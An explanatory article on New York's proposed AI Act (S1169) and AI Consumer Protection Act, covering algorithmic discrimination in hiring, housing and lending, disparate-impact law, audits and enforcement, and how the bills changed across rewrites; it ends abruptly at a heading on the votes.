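# The New York AI Act and Kristen Gonzalez's algorithmic discrimination bills

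## Automated decisions and the discrimination law New York already had

The New York AI Act is a bill in the New York State Legislature that would regulate artificial intelligence systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care. It mainly aims to stop those systems from discriminating against people in legally protected groups. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a Democrat from Queens, introduced it as S1169 in January 2025. She also sponsors the Senate version of a related bill, the AI Consumer Protection Act (S1962, or A768 in the Assembly). The Senate passed the New York AI Act in June 2025 and a rewritten version in June 2026. The Assembly passed neither version, so the bill is not law.

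New York has long prohibited discrimination in hiring, housing and lending, whether a manager or software makes the decision. How much the bills would add depends on how well existing law addresses unintentional discrimination, the usual kind when software is involved.

### How software disadvantages a group without intent

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when the use of an AI system contributes to unjustified worse treatment or outcomes for people in a legally protected group. A company that builds a hiring tool typically starts with records of past applicants, including who was interviewed, who was hired, and who stayed five years. A program finds patterns that distinguish the successful applicants from the rest and uses them to score new applicants. If managers favored men, the successful applicants in the records will be mostly men, and a tool that accurately predicts the managers'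 choices will reproduce their preference. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental résumé-rating program for this reason. The program was trained on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and gave lower ratings to résumés containing the word "women's".

Withholding an applicant's sex or race from the program often fails to prevent discrimination, because other variables, called proxies, carry much of the same information. A ZIP code partly reveals race, a graduation year reveals age, and a gap in employment is more common among women who have had children. The program can use these proxies without any data on race or sex, as long as they correlated with success or failure in the old records. Some proxies also have real predictive value, so a company cannot remove every variable that correlates with a protected trait and expect the tool to remain useful.

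Lending poses a further difficulty because a bank knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. If loan officers once rejected creditworthy applicants from a Black neighborhood, the bank's data contain few repaid loans from that neighborhood to correct the error.

A system can produce misleading results even from accurate and complete data if its developer (whoever builds or trains it) picks the wrong thing to predict. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed this in *Science* in 2019 by studying a widely used program for finding patients who needed extra care. The program used predicted medical costs as a stand-in for illness. The health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients had to be sicker to receive the same score.

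Tenant screening can also discriminate through much simpler rules. In *New York Codifies Disparate Impact*, a lawyer's guide for real-estate agents, Dolgetta (2026) expects claims over rigid income requirements that shut out people with housing vouchers, blanket bans on applicants with criminal records, and credit-score thresholds. He calls AI-driven screening an emerging concern. A landlord who buys a screening score may unknowingly apply several of these rules at once.

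### A worked example

Suppose an employer runs 200 applications through a screening tool, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. The tool passes 50 applicants from group A and 30 from group B. The pass rates are 0.50 and 0.30, so group B's rate is 0.6 times group A's.

Federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for such figures in 1978, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. When one group's selection rate is below four-fifths (0.8) of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. Here group B would have needed 40 passes to meet the four-fifths threshold, but it had 30.

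The figures do show that outcomes differed a good deal, and with groups of this size luck is a poor explanation. If every applicant had the same 40 percent chance of passing, a gap of 20 or more passes would occur less than once in a hundred tries. The ratio alone is not enough to support that conclusion. A tool that passed 5 of 10 applicants from one group and 3 of 10 from the other would also have a ratio of 0.6, but a gap at least that large would occur by luck about half the time.

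A ratio of 0.6 also does not prove that anyone meant to exclude group B or that the employer broke the law. If the job requires a nursing license and fewer applicants from group B hold one, a proper license check could produce the same ratio. A ratio above 0.8 does not rule out discrimination either. Pass rates of 95 and 80 percent give a ratio of 0.84, yet applicants from the second group fail four times as often.

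In discrimination law, a rule or tool has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The four-fifths ratio helps measure the disadvantage. Deciding whether it is justified requires evidence about the job, the tool and the alternatives to the tool, and much of the law concerns who has to produce that evidence.

### The Human Rights Law

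New York's general anti-discrimination statute is the Human Rights Law, article 15 of the state's Executive Law. Its central provision, section 296, bars employers from refusing to hire, dismissing or underpaying someone because of age, race, sex, disability, national origin, immigration status, sexual orientation, gender identity or any of several other traits (Justia, *Unlawful Discriminatory Practices*, 2025). A similar ban applies to landlords and sellers of housing, who also may not discriminate based on a person's lawful source of income, such as a housing voucher. Other provisions cover educational institutions and places open to the public, and section 296-a covers lenders.

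Until the end of 2025, the state's Human Rights Law contained no explicit general standard for disparate impact in jobs or housing. New York courts had already recognized such claims, as *New York State Human Rights Law Amended to Include Disparate Impact* (Dobre, Kaufman and Parkins, 2026) notes for employment. On December 19, 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed two bills that added the standard to the statute. The housing bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the executive law* (2025), took effect immediately, and LegiScan's *NY S04067* (2025) lists it as chapter 649 of that year's laws. The employment bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8338* (2025), became chapter 706. Each bill added a "subdivision 5-a" to section 296, so the code now has two consecutive subdivisions with that number, as CounselStack's *Unlawful discriminatory practices* shows.

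Both subdivisions divide the burden of proof into three steps, none of which requires proof of intent. In the hiring example, a rejected applicant from group B would first have to prove that the tool caused a discriminatory effect, or predictably will cause one. The 50 and 30 passes would be the core of that proof. The employer would then have to prove that the tool is related to the particular job and "consistent with business necessity". This takes actual evidence, not a hypothetical or speculative justification. If the employer proved this, the applicant could still win by proving that another practice would serve the same necessity with a less discriminatory effect. A second tool that picked equally good workers and passed 45 applicants from group B might qualify.

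Under the slightly different housing version, the landlord must prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. A practice that reinforces segregated housing patterns counts by itself as having a discriminatory effect.

Neither subdivision mentions lending, education or health care. Each preserves any broader reading of the law, so a court may still accept a disparate-impact claim against a bank, but the claimant would have to argue for a standard that the statute now spells out for job applicants and tenants. State law also matters more than it did a few years ago because the federal government is retreating from disparate-impact liability. Dolgetta reports that President Trump ordered an end to it "to the maximum degree possible" in April 2025, and that the federal housing department proposed deleting its discriminatory-effects regulations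 in January 2026.

### Who can sue

The Human Rights Law has its own private right of action, meaning that a harmed person can sue without waiting for the state to act. Subdivision 9 of section 297, as published in the New York State Senate's *Section 297 Procedure* (2024), lets any "person claiming to be aggrieved" by an unlawful discriminatory practice go to court for damages and other remedies. Punitive damages are available only in housing cases and cases against private employers. The court may order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees, but a winning defendant must first show that the suit was frivolous.

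The alternative is to file a complaint with the state's Division of Human Rights within three years of the discriminatory act. The division investigates, and one of its attorneys or agents presents the case if it reaches a hearing. It can order compensation and impose civil fines of up to $50,000, or $100,000 for willful, wanton or malicious conduct. A person generally has to choose between the two options, because filing with the division bars a lawsuit unless the division dismisses the complaint on certain grounds. One of those grounds is that the complainant asked, before the hearing, to go to court instead.

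A New Yorker who loses a job or an apartment to a discriminatory algorithm can therefore sue today, whether or not Gonzalez's bill passes. The 2026 version of the bill dropped its express private right of action, but the existing right to sue does not depend on the bill's enforcement clause.

The existing right is hard to use. The first step of a disparate-impact case requires pass rates by group, but a rejected applicant knows only his or her own result, and the employer or its software supplier has the rest. Section 296 does not require anyone to tell applicants that software scored them or to test the software for bias beforehand, so many people with a good claim will never find out that they have one. (New York City's Local Law 144 does require bias audits, but only for certain hiring tools.) Failing to give notice or to test is not itself a discriminatory practice under section 296,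 so a suit over either failure would require new law.

Developers' liability is also unclear. The bans in section 296 mostly name employers, landlords and others who deal with the public directly. Subdivision 6 forbids "any person" to aid or abet discrimination, which might cover a company that sells a biased tool. But the subdivision was plainly not written with software in mind, and it does not specify how much the seller would have to know to be liable.

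### Gonzalez and the LOADinG Act

Gonzalez first won election to the Senate in 2022, in a newly redrawn district that includes northwestern Queens. She chairs its Internet and Technology Committee. Her first large AI bill, the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act (LOADinG Act), dealt with the state's own agencies. Both houses passed it on June 6, 2024, and Hochul signed it on December 21, according to Open States' *S 7543* (2024).

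As the legislature passed it, the act barred agencies from using an automated system to decide on public benefits, or on anything else with a material effect on a person's rights or welfare, without continuing review by a trained human who could change the result. It also required agencies to assess the effects of their systems and protected state employees from losing their jobs or hours to automation.

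The legislature later repealed the human-review and impact-assessment requirements. Bloomberg Government's *NY Worker AI Protections to Sunset in 2028 Under Hochul Changes* (2024) reported that the governor had struck a last-minute deal for changes in exchange for signing the act. A second bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025), carried out that deal. Gonzalez sponsored it and Hochul signed it on February 14, 2025, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*. In place of the repealed requirements, agencies must publish a yearly list of the automated tools they use in employment decisions, and the state must keep a public inventory of its AI systems. The job protections stayed but expire on July 1, 2028. A follow-up, the New York State Senate's *S. 8831*, extended the disclosure of employment tools to local governments, school districts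 and public universities "to the extent feasible"; BillTrack50 (2026) gives its signing date as February 13, 2026.

None of these laws applies to a private employer, landlord or bank. In the Route Fifty interview *Loading Act’s author on New York’s AI agenda*, Gonzalez said the state was deliberately regulated first because it should hold itself to a high standard before regulating companies. She described the New York AI Act as the private-sector bill that came next. Colorado had by then enacted its own AI Act aimed at algorithmic discrimination.

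Gonzalez argued for her bill in a 2025 City & State op-ed, *The window of opportunity for action on AI is closing*. She wrote that AI tools already evaluate job applications, mortgages and insurance coverage for medical procedures, and that consumers rarely have meaningful recourse when a tool makes a mistake. Her claim about recourse is too bleak for discrimination, given section 297 of the Human Rights Law, but it is closer to the truth for ordinary errors. If a program confuses an applicant with a stranger with the same name, and the mistake has nothing to do with a protected trait, that law provides no remedy.

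### How a New York bill moves

A bill becomes law in New York when the Senate and the Assembly pass the same text and the governor signs it. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. Sponsors usually introduce matching bills in the two houses, each with its own number. When a sponsor amends a bill, the legislature issues a new version, called a print, and adds a letter to the bill's number. S1169 is the original New York AI Act, S1169-A is the first amended text and S1169-B is the second.

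The 2025 employment bill moved through both houses quickly. Its first Assembly print let an employer defend a practice by showing a substantial, legitimate interest, while the Senate bill used the stricter-sounding language of job-relatedness and business necessity. The Assembly sponsor then adopted the Senate's wording in a new print, *Assembly Bill A8699A* (New York State Senate, 2025). According to Open States (2025), the Senate passed its bill on June 9, and the Assembly substituted that bill for its own the next day and passed it on June 16. The bill did not reach the governor until December 8. Such delays are common and give a governor months to bargain for changes, as Hochul did over the LOADinG Act.

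Legislative terms last two years, and the current one covers 2025 and 2026. A bill that has passed only one house by the end of the first year goes back to that house, which has to pass it again. The Senate's June 2025 vote for the New York AI Act therefore could not carry over to 2026. Any bill still unfinished at the end of 2026 lapses, and its sponsor must reintroduce it under a new number.

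## January 2025: two bills with different designs

Gonzalez introduced the New York AI Act (S1169) on January 8, 2025, and the AI Consumer Protection Act (S1962) six days later. Both bills deal with AI systems that help make consequential decisions. The original S1169 would have made a company liable if its system discriminated, however careful the company had been, while S1962 would make a company liable for failing to take sensible precautions.

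### What the original S1169 banned

The original version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *New York artificial intelligence act* (2025), would have added an article with two bans to the state's Civil Rights Law. The first would have barred developers and deployers from using, selling or sharing a high-risk AI system that "produces algorithmic discrimination". The second would have barred developers from using, selling or sharing a high-risk system until an independent audit had found that it did not discriminate.

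The bill's definitions gave these bans a wide reach. Consequential decisions included hiring, pay, the automated assignment of tasks to workers, school grading, housing, utilities, health care, credit, policing and legal services. A system was high-risk if it was a "substantial factor" in such a decision, which included anything that "assists in making" the decision. A recruiter who glanced at a software ranking before choosing whom to call would have been using a high-risk system. A system was also high-risk if it had a material impact on someone's rights, safety or welfare, even if no consequential decision was involved. Spreadsheets, spam filters and similar tools were exempt unless they had such an effect.

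The ban on discriminatory systems imposed strict liability, meaning that it applied regardless of fault. If nothing justified the gap between groups A and B in the earlier hiring example, the employer and the developer would both have broken the law, even if both had tested the tool thoroughly. The bill counted only "unjustified" differences as algorithmic discrimination, so an employer could still have defended a proper check for nursing licenses. But it did not define "unjustified" or specify who had to prove it. The Human Rights Law now settles both points for jobs and housing.

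Developers faced the larger change. The Human Rights Law may reach them only through its rule against aiding and abetting, whereas S1169 covered them explicitly. The bill also made them responsible for some of their customers' choices. A hiring tool's pass rates depend on who applies and on the cutoff score each employer picks. A tool could therefore pass its audit and still produce a discriminatory gap at one customer out of fifty, and the bill contained no exception for its developer in that case.

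### Notice, opting out and appeals

S1169 also gave people rights before and after a decision, whether or not the system discriminated. A deployer had to notify them at least five business days before using AI to make or help make the decision. They could then opt out without penalty and have a human decide instead, and the deployer had 45 days to give an answer.

Because five business days is a long wait for someone who needs an apartment or a loan quickly, the deployer had to offer people the option to waive the full notice period when a decision concerned a benefit. Anyone who waived it had to get at least one business day's notice and could still opt out.

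The bill gave the deployer five days after a decision to tell the person that AI had made or assisted with it, and to explain how to appeal. The person could contest the decision, submit information and obtain "meaningful human review". The deployer had to answer the appeal within 45 days, or 90 if it needed more time and explained why. The right to appeal covered every consequential decision made with a high-risk system, including favorable ones. The bill did not require an employer to hold a job open during an appeal, so a successful appeal might have come after someone else had started work.

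A shorter clause would have made developers and deployers legally responsible for the "quality and accuracy" of all consequential decisions. It could have helped an applicant whom a program confused with another person of the same name. The Human Rights Law generally provides no remedy for that mistake.

### Audits, reports and whistleblowers

Every high-risk system needed an outside audit before deployment, another six months after deployment, and further audits at least every eighteen months. The auditor had to test the system's accuracy, measure its disparate impacts in each intended and foreseeable use, and determine whether it produced algorithmic discrimination. The audit also covered data security, privacy compliance and the company's risk management program. The auditor could not use AI for any part of the audit.

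To keep auditors independent, the bill barred companies from hiring an auditor that had done any paid work for them in the previous twelve months, and from tying the auditor's fee to the result. Earlier audits counted as paid work, so a firm that audited a system shortly before launch could not have done the six-month audit. Most companies would therefore have needed at least two auditors for each new system.

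The bill would have required companies to send every audit to the attorney general, including unfavorable ones. They would also have had to file a report before deployment, then every year or after each substantial change, whichever came first. A developer's report would have described the system's software, training data and foreseeable uses. A deployer's report would have covered the costs and benefits to consumers and how the company made money from the system. With each report, the company would have had to attest that the system complied with the law, or that it did or might violate the law and the company had a plan to fix it. The bill did not shield companies that admitted violations. The attorney general would have published the audits and redacted reports in an online database, which might have given rejected applicants evidence of disparate impact that is hard to get today.

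The bill was to take effect immediately, but companies with systems already in use had eighteen months to complete their first reports and audits. It did not make clear whether a developer could keep selling an unaudited system during those months.

Employers could not retaliate against employees who reported violations to the attorney general. They also had to set up an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates to anyone who complained. In the Route Fifty interview, Gonzalez called these protections "key to protecting workers".

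Another section banned social scoring, in language similar to the European Union's AI Act. The ban covered systems that rate people's trustworthiness over time from their behavior or personality, if the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated setting or to treatment out of proportion to the behavior. For example, a landlord could not have rejected tenants because of a trustworthiness score built from their social media posts.

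### The presumption against defendants

The attorney general could ask a court to stop violations, order restitution and impose a civil penalty of up to $20,000 for each violation. The bill did not specify how to count violations. If the employer in the hiring example had notified none of the 200 applicants and a court counted each missing notice as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would have been $4 million.

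Anyone harmed by any violation could also sue for compensatory damages. The court had to award legal fees to "the prevailing party". Read literally, this could include a company that won, even if the suit was not frivolous. Gonzalez's drafters probably meant winning claimants, because the same sentence awards the prevailing party damages.

The most unusual provision concerned motions to dismiss, which defendants file early in a lawsuit to argue that the complaint fails even if its factual claims are true. A bare accusation of discrimination usually does not survive such a motion, but a job applicant generally cannot demand the employer's records until her case has survived it.

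S1169 dealt with this problem by having the judge presume, when ruling on the motion, that the AI system violated the law the claimant had named and that the violation caused the claimed harm. The defendant could rebut the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the usual civil test of "more likely than not". An audit could count toward the rebuttal but was not enough alone. If the defendant failed to rebut the presumption, the case went forward and the applicant could demand the pass rates. Otherwise, the judge decided the motion under the ordinary rules, and the case might still go forward.

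The presumption applied only to the motion to dismiss, so at trial the applicant would have had to prove her case without it. In practice, it would have moved more cases to the stage where companies must hand over records, and many settle then to avoid the cost. The bill's opening findings stated a broader principle, that developers and deployers bear the burden of proving that AI products do no harm.

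A final clause would have added both bans to section 296 of the Human Rights Law. A person harmed by a discriminatory or unaudited system could therefore have complained to the Division of Human Rights or sued under section 297. Someone whose only grievance was a lack of notice would have had to sue under S1169 itself.

### The AI Consumer Protection Act

The second bill, the New York State Senate's *New York artificial intelligence consumer protection act* (2025), would amend the General Business Law. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the same text in the Assembly as A768. From January 1, 2027, developers and deployers of high-risk systems would have to use reasonable care to protect New York residents from "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of algorithmic discrimination. A developer's duty would cover only the system's intended and contracted uses, so an employer that repurposed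 a customer-service tool to screen applicants would generally bear that risk itself.

S1962 also defines algorithmic discrimination more narrowly than S1169, covering "unlawful" rather than "unjustified" differences in treatment or impact. A court would have to look to other statutes, such as the Human Rights Law, to decide whether a difference was unlawful.

Most of the bill sets out what careful companies would have to do. The developer of a hiring tool, for example, would have to give the employer a summary of the training data, the tool's known limitations and risks of bias, its test results, and instructions for using and monitoring it. The employer would use this information to prepare an impact assessment describing the tool's purpose, its discrimination risks and the steps taken to reduce them, and would have to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial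 modification. The employer would also need a risk management program that was reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework, and would have to check every year that the tool was not discriminating.

Both companies would publish summaries of their systems and precautions on their websites. The assessments would stay private unless the attorney general demanded them in an investigation. Companies could generally withhold trade secrets, but a deployer that withheld information from a consumer for that reason would have to tell them.

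Before using a high-risk system on someone, the deployer would have to tell them about the system and its purpose. If the decision went against the person, the deployer would have to give the main reasons, explain how far the system contributed, and identify the type and source of the data. The person could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review "if technically feasible". The bill sets no deadline for the notice or the appeal. It also gives no right to opt out, although Gonzalez told Route Fifty that "a consumer protection bill", possibly S1962, would let people opt out and appeal. A separate rule would require companies to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI, such as a chatbot, unless that is obvious.

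Audits would be optional, but if the attorney general sued, a company that had met its other duties and hired an auditor from the attorney general's approved list would be presumed to have used reasonable care. The attorney general could rebut that presumption. The bill defines the audit as a test of disparate impact on "employees", which is a drafting flaw because a landlord's or bank's audit would need to measure the effect on tenants or borrowers.

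The bill also covers general-purpose models, meaning AI models that can perform many tasks and that other companies build into their products. Their developers would have to document how they trained and tested the models, review that documentation every year, and explain the models' capabilities and limits to companies that build on them. Developers of open-source models with public parameters would be exempt from most of these requirements, as would companies that use a model only internally.

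Other exemptions cover much of the regulated economy. Insurers would count as compliant if they followed the state financial regulator's rules for AI programs. Banks would too if regulators examined them under AI guidance that was at least as strict as the bill and required regular audits. The bill also excludes systems that federal agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration have approved, and some medical recommendations that need a health care provider to carry them out. An employer or landlord could avoid several duties, including the impact assessment, if the developer agreed by contract to take them over and other conditions were met. A company claiming an exemption would have to prove that it qualified.

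Only the attorney general could enforce the bill. During 2027, the attorney general would first have to give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation, and from 2028 could decide whether to do so. A company would also have a defense if it found the violation through red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), fixed it within 60 days, showed that it had mitigated any harm, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework.

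### What S1962 takes from Colorado

S1962 copies much of its structure and wording from Colorado's AI Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). Both list the same eight kinds of consequential decision and impose the same duty of reasonable care. They also have nearly identical rules on developer documents, impact assessments, adverse-decision notices and appeals. Colorado also gave its attorney general exclusive authority to enforce the act and treated banks and insurers as compliant if they met certain other rules, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

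New York's S1962 is stricter than Colorado's act in two respects. Colorado presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it followed the act and the attorney general's rules, without requiring an outside audit, and its act had no section on general-purpose models. But Colorado required developers and deployers to report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovery. S1962 omits that duty, so New York's attorney general might never learn of a problem that a company found in its own tests.

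### How the two designs differ in practice

The original S1169 was stricter than S1962 about results and no more lenient about procedure. Suppose one employer audits its hiring tool, follows the developer's instructions and reviews the results every year, but the tool still produces an unjustified gap between two groups. That employer would have violated the original S1169. Under S1962, it would have a good defense unless it had discovered the gap and kept using the tool unchanged. Now suppose a second employer takes no precautions, but its tool happens to treat both groups alike. It would violate both bills, because S1169 required audits and reports and S1962 requires impact assessments.

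A careful employer could lose a lawsuit even if S1962 became law. Rejected applicants could bring a disparate-impact claim under the Human Rights Law, where taking care does not excuse an unjustified gap between groups. S1962 expressly preserves such claims, and its presumption of reasonable care applies only in cases brought by the attorney general.

S1169 used civil rights law and treated a discriminatory system as a wrong against the person it harmed, while S1962 uses business law and treats a violation as an unfair trade practice. This difference matters less than it might seem, because New York's business law also normally lets consumers sue over deceptive practices. S1962's drafters deliberately excluded violations of the bill from that right. An applicant who received no notice could have sued under S1169, but under S1962 she would have to persuade the attorney general to act. Gonzalez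 later moved S1169 closer to S1962 on liability by replacing its ban on discriminatory results with a duty of reasonable care, according to the New York State Senate's text of S1169-B.

### The May 2025 package

The New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Legislators Announce Transformative AI Legislative Package* (2025) describes a package of AI bills that Gonzalez promoted on May 20, 2025. It included S1169 but not S1962. Two other bills in the package regulated automated decisions about people. Gonzalez's S7599, the New York State Senate's *Automated decision-making by government agencies* (2025), required human review and bias testing of government systems, and agencies had to stop using any system found discriminatory in testing. Hochul signed an amended version on December 19, 2025, according to LegiScan's *NY S07599* (2025), but the follow-up law S8831 repealed its article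 on automated decisions. The other bill, Senator Cordell Cleare's S6471, covered landlords. Its amended text, the New York State Senate's *Use of automated housing decision making tools* (2025), requires a yearly independent analysis of a screening tool's disparate impact, a public summary of the results, and 24 hours' notice to applicants, who may request another selection process.

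## June 2025 to December 2026: two rewrites, two Senate votes and no law

Gonzalez rewrote the New York AI Act twice, each time a few days before the Senate passed it. The first rewrite, S1169-A (June 9, 2025), replaced liability for discriminatory results with a duty of reasonable care. The second, S1169-B (May 29, 2026), dropped the express private right of action and the right to opt out, and required human review of every consequential decision. Assemblymember Michaelle Solages sponsored the matching Assembly bill, A8884, which never came to a vote.

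### S1169-A: from results to reasonable care

Under the New York State Senate's text of S1169-A, a company would have broken the law by failing to take "reasonable care to prevent foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination". An unjustified gap between groups A and B would no longer have been enough to make the employer in the hiring example liable. A court would have asked what the employer could have foreseen and what it did about it. The tool's developer could have defended itself by showing that it had tested the tool and warned customers about risky cutoff scores.

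Both rewrites kept an older clause that makes this change less clear. It makes developers and deployers "legally responsible" for the quality and accuracy of consequential decisions, including any algorithmic discrimination that results from the system. Read literally, the clause restores the liability for results that the new standard removed. That reading would leave the duty of care with little effect, so a court might well read the clause more narrowly, as a rule that companies cannot escape responsibility by blaming the software.

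S1169-A also moved the first audit from before launch to within six months after it, and replaced the test for disparate impacts with an assessment of whether the company had taken reasonable care. The auditor also had to review the company's risk management program and, for deployers, the system's accuracy. The new audit requirements did not include calculating pass rates by group, although the attorney general could have added that by rule. Auditors could use AI for part of their work.

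The new timetable conflicted with another provision of the bill. It gave companies six months after launch to finish the first audit, but the other provision made it a discriminatory practice to use or sell a high-risk system without a completed audit. S1169-B removed that provision.

S1169-A also covered fewer decisions and systems. It removed school grading, utilities, government services and the automated assignment of tasks to workers from the list of consequential decisions. A system that merely "assists in making" a decision no longer counted as a substantial factor; it had to be material to the decision or capable of changing the outcome. A recruiter who glanced at a software ranking could argue that it played no material part, but the ranking would still count if it could have changed whom she called.

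Developers of general-purpose products gained a safe harbor. A company that sells a chatbot to businesses, for example, could have avoided nearly all of the bill's duties if every business customer signed a contract not to use it as a high-risk system. The company would also have had to take reasonable steps to prevent or detect such use, advertise the restriction and keep the contracts for five years. If an employer then broke that contract by using the chatbot to rank résumés, the employer would have been liable, not the developer.

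The bill kept the private right of action. According to the New York State Assembly's text of A8884, which matched S1169-A, people could sue over missing notices, audits, reports and several other violations, but the list omitted the section containing the duty of care, which became important later. To sue over careless discrimination itself, people would have had to use the Human Rights Law, to which the bill again added that violation.

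### S1169-B: human review for everyone, but no opt-out

S1169-B kept the duty of care and changed much of the rest. It would require deployers to tell people about the AI system at the start of their dealings, instead of five business days before using it. An employer could do this with a prominent statement on its online application form. The bill no longer let people ask for a human to decide in place of the software. Instead, the deployer would have to conduct "meaningful human review" of every consequential decision made with a high-risk system, whether or not anyone complained.

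The reviewer must understand the system's risks and limitations, be trained to use it, and be able to change the decision. This requirement goes beyond the earlier versions, which required human involvement only when someone opted out or appealed. But an applicant who opted out under S1169-A would have had a decision made without the software, whereas a reviewer under S1169-B could look at the tool's score before forming a view.

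The bill does not specify how much work the review involves. Its definition refers to review and control "of the AI system", while the duty covers each decision. An employer might argue that a trained recruiter who monitors the tool and can override it is already reviewing every decision. A stricter reading would require the recruiter to consider each application, and the employer would lose much of the time saved by using screening software. The bill also does not specify whether the review must happen before the applicant hears the result.

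Companies gained two cheaper ways to meet the audit requirement. A satisfactory audit under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI, would be enough. That audit examines a company's management system, so the company could pass without anyone testing a particular hiring tool's pass rates. A company could also use one of its own employees as the auditor if an outside audit would cost more than 1 percent of the company's fair market value, which is $30,000 for a firm worth $3 million. The employee would not be independent in the ordinary sense, and the company would have to report who conducted the audit and how.

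The results would also be harder for outsiders to see. Companies would file their audits and reports with the state's Department of Financial Services instead of the attorney general, and there would no longer be a public database where a rejected applicant could look up the employer's audit online. The attorney general would still write rules for redacting sensitive information from the reports, which suggests that the drafters expected some of them to become public.

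S1169-B also changed the safe harbor. S1169-A exempted developers that barred high-risk use of their systems. S1169-B drops that exemption and states that a developer which does not intend its system for high-risk use "shall" sign contracts with its customers barring such use and take the other precautions. Read literally, the bill would require the maker of an ordinary business chatbot to have a signed contract with every company using it, even if none of them wanted to screen job applicants. The maker would have eighteen months to bring existing contracts into line.

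The bill exempts state and local government, public school districts and public universities, including the State University of New York, but would cover a private college that used software to choose its students. It also drops law enforcement from the list of consequential decisions and excludes radiology from health care. It no longer names pregnancy, height or weight as protected traits, although the definition still includes any class protected under other state or federal law.

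| | S1169 (January 2025) | S1169-A (June 2025) | S1169-B (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability for discrimination | Discriminatory result | Lack of reasonable care | Lack of reasonable care |
| Notice before the decision | Five business days | Five business days | At the start of dealings |
| Notice after the decision | Within five days | Within five days | Within ten days |
| Right to opt out | Yes | Yes, but not combined with an appeal | No |
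| Human review | On appeal | On appeal | Every decision, and on appeal |
| First audit of a new system | Before deployment | Within six months after launch | Within six months after launch |
| Auditor | Outside party | Outside party | Outside party, or an employee if the outside cost exceeds 1% of the firm's value; ISO 42001 audit accepted |
| Public database | Yes | Yes | No |
| State and local government | No general exemption | No general exemption | Exempt |
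| Maximum penalty per violation | $20,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 for developers, $10,000 for deployers |
| Express private right of action | Any violation | Most violations, but not the duty of care | None for applicants or consumers |
| Effective date | Immediately | One year after becoming law; audit section after two | One year after becoming law; audit section after two |

### One employer under both rewrites

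S1169-A kept most of the original timetable. If the employer with 200 applicants started using its résumé-screening tool on January 4, after all parts of the law had taken effect, it would have to give five business days' notice before the tool scored anyone, let applicants opt out, and, within five days of using the tool, tell the rest how to appeal.

Under S1169-B, the notice could appear when the applicant opened the form, and the tool could score the résumé the same day. A trained recruiter would have to review all 200 decisions, including the 80 that favored the applicant. The employer would then have ten days to tell people that it had used the tool. The deadlines for answering appeals did not change.

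The audit dates are also the same in both prints. The employer would need its first audit by July 4, a second within a year of submitting the first, and another every two years after that. The tool's developer would need an audit every year. Both prints allowed more time for systems already in use. If S1169-B had become law on June 30, 2026, its duties would have taken effect a year later, and an employer already using the tool by then would have had until the end of December 2028 to file its first report and audit.

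If a court counted each missing notice separately, an employer that notified none of the applicants would still face up to $4 million under S1169-A, but only $2 million under S1169-B. Failing to review the 200 decisions could add another $2 million under S1169-B. Under S1169-A, the applicants could also have sued over the missing notices. Few could have proved a large loss from a missing notice alone, so the employer's main risks would have been legal fees and the presumption that helped such suits survive a motion to dismiss.

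### Could a rejected applicant still sue?

S1169-B has no clause that lets applicants or consumers sue over violations of the bill. The short description in BillTrack50's *NY S01169* mentions only enforcement by the attorney general, while the description of the earlier Assembly text in BillTrack50's *NY A08884* also lists a private right of action. But a close reading of the New York State Senate's text suggests that some private suits would still be possible.

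Section 106 of the proposed law makes it an "unlawful discriminatory practice" to fail to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. A later part of the bill adds violations of section 106 to the list of unlawful discriminatory practices in the Human Rights Law, which already lets people sue over the practices on that list. A rejected applicant from group B could therefore sue the employer or the tool's developer, and would presumably have to show that the defendant's carelessness had harmed her.

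A defendant could reply that the legislature deliberately removed the private right of action and that a court should not restore it through another statute. The wording favors the applicant, because the drafters deleted one right to sue but kept the amendment to the Human Rights Law, where another was plainly available. No court has ruled on this, since the bill is not law.

The enforcement section supports the applicant's reading. Section 114 lists the provisions the attorney general can enforce in court, and it omits the duty of care in section 106. S1169-A has the same omission, so it is probably not a slip in the second rewrite. The drafters may have meant the duty to be enforced through the Human Rights Law. But the list does contain at least one apparent mistake, because it includes section 107, which only defines who is covered and cannot really be violated.

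The omission may not matter much to the attorney general in practice. Once a case over missing notices or audits is in court, the judge can impose penalties for any "violation of this article", a phrase broad enough to include section 106. The attorney general could also rely on the listed clause about responsibility for the quality and accuracy of decisions.

Section 106, the surviving route, would add little for a job applicant suing an employer, because the disparate-impact claim that New York wrote into the Human Rights Law in December 2025 does not require proof that the employer was careless. It would be more useful against a developer, which the existing law may reach only as an aider or abettor. It could also help someone turned away by a bank, private college or hospital, because the new disparate-impact provisions mention only jobs and housing.

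The second rewrite still took a good deal away from applicants. They could not sue an employer for failing to give notice, skipping the human review or never auditing its tool. They would also lose the presumption, because S1169-B limits it to proceedings that the attorney general brings under section 114. The attorney general needs the presumption less, because the office can already subpoena a company's records.

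Employees might keep a broader right than applicants. The whistleblower section lets "an employee harmed by a violation of this article" ask a court for relief, and it does not expressly limit that relief to cases of retaliation. The definition of an employee does not include someone who only applied for a job. A worker who lost a promotion because nobody reviewed the software's decision could try to use the section, but a court might reject the attempt because the provision is among the whistleblower protections.

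### The votes

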